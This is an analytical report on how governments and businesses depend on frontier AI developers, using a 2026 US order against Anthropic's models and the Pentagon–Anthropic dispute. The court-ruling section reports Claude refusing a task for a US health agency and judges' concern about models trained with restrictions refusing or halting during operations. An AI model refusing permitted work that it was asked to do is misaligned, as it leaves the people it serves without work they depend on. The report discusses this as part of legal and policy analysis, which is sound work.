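The long-term harm could be larger, since some customers may now hesitate to rely on Anthropic. The company told investors that similar government actions could happen again and damage its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

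### What customers lost

Legion, a California company that makes software for lawyers and employs programmers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. It said the order had instantly taken away the newest tool at the centre of its development work. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes the company calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential".

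Legion had a legal reason for such strong words, because courts rarely suspend an order unless the plaintiff shows irreparable harm. The model had been on sale for three days. Legion also argued that ground lost to competitors during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). But its competitors had lost Fable 5 too, so Legion could have fallen behind only companies that used other developers' models.

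Still, losing the model disrupted the teams that had started building on it, which total usage figures can hide. When Fable 5 returned, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway recovered almost exactly to its previous level, but Vercel found that nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. This doesn't prove that nine in ten early users left. If 100 teams had used the model in June and all of them returned alongside 900 new ones, nine in ten would also be new. But because total volume was about the same, the original teams must have been using the model much less than before.

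Most businesses could manage with a cheaper model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that 45 percent of tokens went to the most capable models, and some companies had chosen settings that steer employees away from them. Losing the newest model for three weeks does little harm to such a company, but it does much more to a security team or a software company that needs the extra ability.

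### Why the June case was a mild test

All four quantities were favourable in June. Fable 5 had a small share of the market because it was so new, although it already received 22 requests through Vercel's gateway for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was a good substitute, and customers could reach it through the same account, often by changing a single setting. The chips that had been running Fable 5 were still available to run Opus 4.8.

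Anthropic's customers also had less reason to leave than they might have had a month later, because OpenAI's comparable new model, GPT-5.6, did not go on general sale until 9 July. If it had already been on sale, more customers might have switched, which would have hurt Anthropic but indicated a more resilient market.

The case therefore shows that the market can cope with losing a new model for a few weeks while its developer stays in business. If a government removed the whole developer, its older models would go too, and its computing capacity would sit unused until someone else could take it over.

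### Losing a whole developer

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 19 percent of the chips held by the five American developers it compared at the end of 2025. To replace all of Anthropic's computing capacity, the other four would need about 24 percent more than they had. But developers also use chips for training and research, and they could divert some of these to serving customers. If each of the five uses half its chips for training, the other four could serve all of Anthropic's customers by diverting about a quarter of their training chips, which would delay their next models.

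That calculation assumes that any developer's models and chips can do the work equally well. It also relies on a guess about how much computing goes to training, which developers don't publish. The evidence on actual spare capacity is less reassuring. In April 2026, users complained that Claude's performance had declined, and *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described public doubts about whether the company could serve its newest customers. VentureBeat (2026) listed computing shortages among the main threats to Anthropic's lead. A developer that struggles to keep up with its own growth can't take on many of another developer's customers.

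Suppliers can expand quickly for some kinds of work. Token volume on Vercel's gateway grew by 59 percent in July, more than the 47 percent needed to replace Anthropic's June tokens. But much of the growth was in cheap models, and the gateway is a small part of the market. A developer that can easily find enough chips to serve the gateway's customers may not have enough to serve the whole market.

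Large customers would probably get the available capacity. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. A rival with limited spare capacity would have good reason to sign those five before signing thousands of smaller firms.

Replacing a whole developer also takes longer than replacing a single model. The US Department of Defense fell out with Anthropic early in 2026, and by mid-June it said that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other developers' models (Fortune, 2026). Up to a third of the work was therefore still on Claude after three to four months. The department had an interest in making the move look successful, and it probably moved the easiest work first. Most companies should be able to switch faster, because security approvals for military systems are unusually slow, but it would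 still take them weeks or months if they use Claude in many systems.

How long a company needs to switch models also depends on how it uses them. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is hard to replace because companies have built it into their compliance procedures and the systems that test and release their software. Vercel's customers, by contrast, chose a service designed for changing models. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five moved at least a quarter of their usage to different models. A bank that spent six months getting one tool approved would find it harder to switch.

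### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

In one earlier case, a whole country lost access to a developer's main product. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting its training data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data.

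The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the suspension affected programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in output among users in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days, to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. In the first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they analyzed the hourly output of more than 8,000 users. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, which may explain some of the recovery.

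Their later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users. It finds that, for a short time without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. The larger study is probably the better guide, so the widely quoted halving of output should not be taken as the general effect of losing an AI model. Perhaps beginners in 2023 lost as much time on the chatbot's mistakes as they saved by using it.

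The effects of Italy's 2023 block were brief or mixed, but they are weak evidence of what a ban would do today. In 2023 most programmers copied code to and from a chat window, and when they lost access they went back to writing it themselves. A company whose agents handle customer requests day and night in 2026 may no longer have the staff to do that work by hand. The block also didn't test the market's spare capacity, because Italy was a small part of the world market and its users could get around the block.

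### What happens in a bankruptcy

A developer can also fail because it runs out of money, which may hurt its customers much less than a ban would.

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. When it announced the sale, the company said that the service would keep running and that user data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

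The investors lost nearly everything, but the service survived. However, TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats. A business that sends confidential documents to a developer would want to know in advance who might own its data after a bankruptcy.

A frontier developer would be harder to sell this way. Character.AI was by then an application company that relied largely on models trained by others, and a small buyer could afford it. A buyer for Anthropic or OpenAI would need billions of dollars to keep the chips running during the sale. Many of the companies with that much money are competitors or cloud suppliers, so competition authorities might object. National security officials could also reject foreign buyers. If the sale took a year, customers would have time to leave, but the business would shrink as they did.

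A bankruptcy court can't restore a model that a government has banned, because the new owner would be under the same order.

### Paying two developers and being able to switch

Multi-sourcing means keeping models from more than one developer in use so that one can replace another. The available surveys measure whether a business pays more than one developer, which is a looser criterion.

Businesses have diversified quickly, judging by the share that pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found that 16 percent of all businesses in its data paid both in January 2026, up from 8 percent a year earlier. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) put the share at 52 percent of businesses that used at least one of the two, which is about 28 percent of all businesses at July's adoption rates.

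| Share of all Ramp businesses | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying both | 16% | about 28% |
| Paying OpenAI but not Anthropic | about 20% | about 11% |
| Paying Anthropic but not OpenAI | about 4% | about 15% |

Even as multi-sourcing became more common, the market became less exposed to the loss of OpenAI and more exposed to the loss of Anthropic. In January, about 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and those that did not were only about 4 percent of all businesses. By July, the share of businesses that paid Anthropic but not OpenAI had roughly quadrupled (last row). Some of these businesses may have paid Google or another developer, and the July figures are estimates.

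Many of the second accounts may also be small. Slash looked at software companies and start-ups and counted a developer only if a company spent at least $100 with it in a month or made at least three payments. By that test, 15.4 percent of the companies used both in July, down from 26.8 percent in June. Slash's small sample makes the change unreliable, but both figures are far below Ramp's 52 percent, as one would expect if many companies have one main developer and a few subscriptions to another.

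A company has to prepare a second account before it can serve as a backup. It has to test the other model on its own tasks, rewrite instructions that worked only with the first, and connect the model to the same documents and tools. Lawyers and security staff have to approve the model for the same data. The second account also needs a high enough usage limit, since developers cap how much each customer can send. A cautious company might route 5 percent of its daily work through the backup to notice when an update breaks something.

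A tested backup isn't obviously worth the money for every company. Suppose AI is worth $3 million a year to a company, or about $8,200 a day, and switching suppliers takes 60 days without preparation but two with a tested backup. The backup then saves about $477,000 if the supplier disappears for two months or more. If it costs $50,000 a year to maintain, it pays for itself only when the yearly chance of such a loss is above roughly one in ten. A company that considers a long suspension unlikely might reasonably do without a backup.

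Even companies with good backups might not be able to use them if they all switched on the same day. Each may have tested that OpenAI's models can do its work, but none can test whether OpenAI has enough chips to serve all of them at once. A customer can reduce this risk by paying to reserve capacity. It can also keep an open-weight model on its own machines, which may be worse than the model it lost but doesn't depend on another developer's spare capacity.

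## When a government depends on a developer as a customer

A buyer depends on a supplier to the extent that losing that supplier would disrupt its work. The harm is greater if the best replacement is much worse or if switching takes a lot of work. The amount a buyer spends is a poor measure of this dependence. A ministry might spend $50 million a year on a chatbot it could replace in a week, and depend more on the supplier of a $2 million model that runs inside every system its intelligence analysts use.

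Hold-up happens when one side extracts better terms from the other after the other has committed, because the other now depends on the deal and would find it hard to leave. When one large buyer deals with a few sellers, either side can do this. A government may depend on a developer, but a developer that has spent two years obtaining security clearances and training a special version of its model for the military can do little with that version if the military ends the deal. In 2026, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic accused each other of something close to hold-up.

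### A bargaining example

Suppose an AI service is worth 100 to a government and costs 20 to supply. A deal creates a gain of 80, and if the two sides split it equally, the price is 60.

Now suppose a rival's product is worth 85 to the government, also costs 20 to supply, and is on sale at cost. The government could gain 65 by buying it, so it won't accept less from the first supplier. The first supplier's better product adds only 15 to that gain. If the government and the first supplier split the 15 equally, the supplier gets 7.5 above its cost, a price of 27.5. The government still buys the better product, but the rival's presence has cut the price by more than half.

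In general, if the service is worth v and costs c, and the government would gain u from its next best option, the price is

p = c + (v − c − u)/2

Any cost of switching to the rival makes that option worth less.

| Government's position | Gain from next best option (u) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | 60 |
| Rival, no cost of switching | 65 | 27.5 |
| Rival, switching costs 30 | 35 | 42.5 |
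| Rival tested in advance, switching costs 5 | 60 | 30 |

A government that agreed to pay 27.5 and then built its systems around the product could face a price of 42.5 at renewal. A tested backup would lower that price to 30. The backup is therefore worth up to 12.5 to the government even if it is never used, and it also protects against an outage.

The supplier's commitments matter in the same way. Suppose it has to spend the whole 20 on a military version before the two sides settle the price, and nobody else wants that version. It then has no further costs, so the two sides evenly split the 35 left after subtracting the government's 65 from 100. The price is 17.5, and the supplier loses 2.5. A supplier that foresees this will refuse to build the version without a contract.

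A government can also damage a supplier's business with everyone else, which ordinary buyers can't do. If refusing would cost the supplier 40 in other sales, an agreement is worth 40 more to it. The two sides then have 55 to split instead of 15, and the price falls to 7.5, far below cost. The supplier accepts because losing 12.5 is better than losing 40.

The same reasoning applies to contract terms other than price. The Pentagon and Anthropic, for example, argued about what the military could do with the model.

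### From contract to ban

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI for contracts worth up to $200 million each, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). In its classified systems, however, it relied on Anthropic alone. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's technology, later said "we were single-threaded on one vendor", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

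The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and a version for government called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

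In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a new platform meant to give more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to AI. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and on the use of data about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with such data. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

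Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

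These two threats imply opposite views of how much the department depended on Claude. The department would have no need to compel a supplier if it had many good alternatives, and it would have good reason not to ban a product it couldn't do without. Both views may have been partly true, since the department could replace Claude eventually but not within that week.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense. He also threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred any company doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk,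 Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) quoted him as saying that the military would never be "held hostage" by technology companies, which is in effect an accusation of hold-up.

The ban on commercial activity was far more dangerous to Anthropic than the loss of its contract. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of the $65 billion annual revenue rate the company reached later in 2026. But Google and Amazon, which supply much of Anthropic's computing, also work for the military, and Hegseth's post, read literally, would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the military as customers.

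The department signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael, who had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". They did not reach a deal. On 5 March the department told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two courts, two laws

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under the newer one. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March, which reached opposite results.

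| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Blocks the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the label during the case |
| 8 April | Washington | Refuses to suspend the second designation during the case |
| 27 August | California | Finds the government's measures unlawful |
| 25 September | Washington | Upholds the second designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The first designation relied on a 2010 law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. Michael's memo had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it can't reach a deployed model, which is a fixed copy that the department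 tests before use. The government stopped defending the memo's claim and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic to leave future models untouched.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority applied a 2018 law that refers to "any person" rather than an adversary. The majority found ample support for treating Claude as a risk because Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It also concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on regulation.

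The wording of the laws explains part of the judges' disagreement, but they also interpreted the same events differently. In one case, Claude refused a task for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin treated this as a minor problem that Anthropic had helped to fix. The Washington majority considered it reasonable, given such refusals, to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (quoted in Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

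Together, the rulings let the department exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain but do not allow the wider ban. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reports that Lin's decision also covered final orders by eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, to stop using Anthropic's products.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

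### Who should set the terms

The department argues that decisions about military force belong to officials who answer to voters and the law. In its view, a software company should not be able to use its terms of service to prohibit a use that Congress has not prohibited. The Washington majority agreed that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

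Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders suggested the department could call them in real time to request an exception. A commander under attack can't rely on making such a call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

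Anthropic argues that a seller can decide what it sells, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. The company objected to being punished but did not claim a right to the department's business, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the department could have ended the relationship gradually through ordinary procurement channels. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

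Both sides accept that the department may choose another supplier, so the dispute is about how much more it may do. Ending one contract would not have removed Claude from military systems, because contractors had built it into products they sell to the department. Some instruction to those contractors was therefore reasonable. It is much harder to justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude for unrelated work. The government's lawyers told the court that the designation did not cover such use, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

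Hegseth's accusation of hold-up fits the facts poorly, because Anthropic was not using the department's dependence to get better terms. The two restrictions had been in place from the start, and Anthropic had offered to relax others. The department asked for a change after both sides had committed. But officials could reply that a restriction which hardly matters in a small trial gives the supplier much more influence once the military relies on the model in combat.

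The department also found that punishment doesn't always win concessions. Anthropic refused, though it later estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Either it valued the two restrictions more than that revenue, or it expected the courts to intervene, as one did within a month. Disputes over principle can be harder to settle than disputes over price, because some companies won't give up a principle for any amount of money.

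### How long replacement took

Michael gave two progress reports. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) covers the second. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) relayed the BBC's report on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the order | Work moved to other models |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | about 108 | about two-thirds |
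| 10 September | 195 | about 90 percent |
| 5 October | 220 | all |

The removal took a little over seven months and ended about five weeks after the deadline in the March memo, though MeriTalk gives a later deadline of 29 September. If the work moved at a steady pace between these dates, the average piece took about three months to replace. The figures are rough because they come from an official with an interest in showing success, and the September figure covers classified systems while the June figure may be broader.

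The department kept using Claude during those months, so it lost little service. If Claude had stopped working on 27 February, the department would have gone without it for about three months at the same pace. It would presumably have moved faster in an emergency, but not fast enough to finish within the few days that many businesses need.

Work on classified systems was slow because the model has to run on approved machines that are cut off from the internet, rather than on a public cloud. Both the cloud provider and the department have to test it first, and staff who work on it need clearances. According to iNews24, the department missed its target because Claude was built into several different systems.

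The best known of these is the Maven Smart System, an intelligence-sorting and analysis platform run by the software company Palantir. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier, so by his account the remaining tenth was in systems other than Maven.

Adding suppliers was slow even for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil when it opened in December 2025, and officials said the others would soon follow. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models arrived on 31 August, nearly nine months later. The dispute had derailed the plan to add Claude.

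Together, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI filled the gap Anthropic left. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. However, an unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. That comparison reflects the platform more than the models, because GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or connect the model to email.

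The department apparently still wanted Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In April, news reports in the court record indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying it. The department could replace Claude for everyday analysis, but it seems to have had no equally good substitute for finding security flaws.

It is unclear how much the switch cost the department. The department had to pay for new contracts, testing, retraining and rewriting software, and officials spent months on work that added few new abilities. Trade associations told the California court that contractors among their members had to re-engineer products to keep their contracts. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner moved a project for the US Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

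### With one supplier, or one set of terms

If Anthropic had been the only developer, the department could not have switched to another one over six months. It would have had to accept the restrictions, do without the technology or compel the company to supply it. Officials would not have dared to carry out a threatened ban, so they would probably have turned to the Defense Production Act.

Compelling Anthropic to cooperate might have solved less than it seemed to. The two restrictions were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems, so an order could have lifted them immediately. But Claude's training also affects what it will do, and removing a trained tendency to refuse requires engineers to retrain and test the model, so the department would have depended on the skill and goodwill of the people it was coercing.

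The department would have been in a similar position if several developers had imposed the same two restrictions. In the bargaining example, the rival's product helps the government only because it is for sale on acceptable terms. If every developer had refused to support autonomous weapons, having five developers instead of one would have given the department no more choice on that point, though it could still have used competition among them to get a better price for everything else.

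The department could also have run an open-weight model on its own machines for the two prohibited uses. Such models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to eight months, which may be good enough for surveillance, since that mostly involves sorting large amounts of data. An autonomous weapon needs reliability that even the best models may not have, so a model that lags behind them would be a worse choice.

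Anthropic's refusal had only a limited effect on what the military can do, because the other developers accepted the department's terms. This is leakage from a private rule, since the work moved to developers the rule did not cover. The refusal kept Anthropic's models out of the two uses and drew public attention to those uses, but it could not keep AI out of them. Dozens of employees of other AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, supported Anthropic in court. If enough of them had persuaded their employers to adopt the same limits, the department would have been in a much weaker position.

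### Ways to reduce dependence

The department now wants to use models from several developers. Michael called relying on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind the frontier. The July 2025 contracts did little to prevent that reliance, since they gave three other companies a right to sell to the department but did not put their models into classified systems. A second model can serve as a backup only if it is already cleared, tested and in regular use.

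Using several suppliers also costs a government more than it costs most businesses. Each developer needs cleared staff and its own security review, and the department has to repeat the tests for every new model. If the added expense exceeds what a backup saves through lower prices and less disruption, a second supplier makes sense only for important systems. The department also reduces the number of developers willing to supply it by insisting on "any lawful use". It began with four and now has three, which no longer include the company whose model tied for first place on the September capability index.

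Portable software makes it easier to switch models. An intelligence tool can send requests through a standard connection and keep the instructions for each model in a separate file. Changing models then means editing that file and repeating the tests, instead of rebuilding the tool. The tests matter most, because a model that gives slightly different answers can disrupt every later step. A platform such as Maven can make this switch once for thousands of users, but the government then depends on Palantir, which may be harder to replace than any model.

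Running models on government systems protects against sudden withdrawal, and the department already had this protection with Claude. Anthropic could not switch off a deployed copy or see what users asked it. A hosted service gives much less protection, as customers found in June when Anthropic had to switch off its newest models overnight. But a copy on a government server does not improve unless it is replaced. If competitors' models get better every few months, the government needs a new version within about a year, and the developer can then ask for new terms. A contract could reduce that risk by fixing the terms for future versions in advance.

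Smaller defence suppliers have gained from the dispute. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reports a surge of interest from commanders and investors in start-ups such as Smack Technologies and EdgeRunner AI. Smack had 19 employees, so it can't train a frontier model, which takes billions of dollars. Such firms can supply specialised tools, and may be more willing to accept the military's terms because the military is their main customer. But if their products run on one large developer's model, the Pentagon still depends on that developer and has no contract with it. Products that work with several models, including an open-weight one, would reduce that dependence.

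## Governments without a frontier developer of their own

When the US Department of Defense gave up Claude, it moved the work to three other American companies, all subject to American law. A health ministry in Berlin or Nairobi that uses the same products depends on both a foreign company and the foreign government that can order the company to stop providing them. Almost every country outside the United States and China is in this position.

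Under an ordinary contract, a customer can claim compensation if a developer breaks its promises, but usually not if the developer's government has made keeping them illegal. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey study, that buying through a cloud company did not help in June 2026 either. The order applied to Anthropic, so customers who had bought its newest models through a cloud company lost access to them when everyone else did.

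### Control of central nodes

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many economic networks run through a few central nodes, and a state with legal authority over a node can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). One of their examples is SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

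The chokepoint effect applies well to AI models. Akimitsu traces the underlying idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can turn a smaller partner's dependence on trade into political power. Suppose a country accounts for 1 percent of an American developer's sales but gets most of its advanced AI from that developer. If the country were cut off, the developer would lose 1 percent of its sales, while the country would lose most of its supply.

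The panopticon effect applies less well to AI. A developer that hosts a model can in principle read what customers send it, and American investigators with a warrant can demand data that American companies store abroad, so a foreign ministry that enters diplomatic cables into a hosted chatbot has reason to worry. But SWIFT's records show who pays whom across much of the banking system, while a developer sees only its own customers' requests, and not even those when customers run the model on their own machines.

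AI models are also easier to replace than SWIFT. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a company can use a French model even if everyone else uses Claude, with lower quality as the main drawback.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect coercion to drive customers away, as it did in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Allies may likewise want their own AI models, but the comparison is a poor guide to whether they can succeed, because a navigation satellite provides the same service in its tenth year as in its first, while an AI model can fall behind within months.

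### What allies lost in June 2026

After months of talks, European officials were close to getting access to Anthropic's strongest model when the order arrived. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the organisations that the order cut off, but ENISA probably lost only an offer of access, because it did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September.

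Foreign and American customers alike were without Fable 5 for about 18 days, but how long users waited for Mythos 5 depended partly on nationality. The partners readmitted on 26 June were American, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Some early testers had never lost access to an older preview version, including the American security companies Dragos and Cisco, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited about three months for access.

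Governments responded first by asking for exemptions. The British government reportedly spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House, and an anonymous source told the Telegraph that the answer was "zero chance" (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (China Daily, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026). The Commission then negotiated with the White House because Anthropic could not restore the service.

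In public, ministers were calmer than many other politicians. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the government was in touch with Washington and that it was not for her to comment on American export decisions. In the same debate, a peer said they saw no hidden agenda, noting that American companies had lost access to the models too. Christakis likewise argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

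That seems right about the motive. But the letter itself let Americans keep using the models and made no exception for allies, and American companies were the first to get Mythos 5 back. Knowing that the next interruption may be unintentional also does little to help a hospital plan for it.

The direct damage was probably small, as it was for American customers. Cyber defenders had more reason for concern, because a government can lose access to a model that finds security flaws while attackers keep using open-weight ones. In July, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. It reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven attempts in ten. More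 than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries signed a letter calling for an end to the June restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

### What leverage the EU keeps

The EU can still influence individual developers, because they want access to its market. Suppose five American developers each make €2 billion a year in profit there, and each gives European customers €2 billion of benefit beyond what they pay. If the EU excludes one, that developer loses €2 billion. Its customers move to the other four and lose perhaps €200 million from lower quality and disruption, a tenth of the developer's loss. If the EU excludes all five, and customers have no good alternative, the developers lose €10 billion and so do the customers.

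The EU is therefore in a strong position when it enforces its rules against one company, but in a much weaker one in a dispute with the US government, which could involve all five. Its market power doesn't help against an order like the one in June, because threatening to ban a model won't bring it back and a fine won't persuade a developer to break American export law.

Developers have a commercial reason to take Europe's side in Washington, since foreign customers provide a growing share of their income. That income did not prevent the June order, though it may have given Anthropic another reason to work for a quick settlement.

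American pressure can also weaken European policy before any dispute starts. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes a package of technology laws, proposed by the European Commission on 3 June, that would require only about 10 percent of public cloud contracts to meet a strong standard of European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European suppliers, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had softened it under pressure from Washington.

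Allies have a different kind of leverage, through the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, and Germany, Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts of the chain. The German Marshall Fund argues that no export control on frontier AI can work without these countries. But they would find it difficult to use that position as a threat. Withholding the machines would take years to affect American AI services, while the US government can stop a model in an evening. The US government could also retaliate against ASML in California, where the company makes key parts of its light sources.

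### The UK's access by agreement

The UK has a smaller market than the EU, but it can offer developers skilled testing. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models for dangerous abilities, usually before release, through voluntary agreements with developers. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI's access was less certain by autumn.

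| Release in 2026 | AISI's access before release |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No, according to the Financial Times |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, 22 September | White House asked the developers to wait for American tests |

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Anthropic did not explain its decision and that officials in London feared American developers were becoming protectionist. The cause of the next gap is clearer. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House wanted American officials to review the September models before foreign partners saw them. A US official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. On 11 October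 the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

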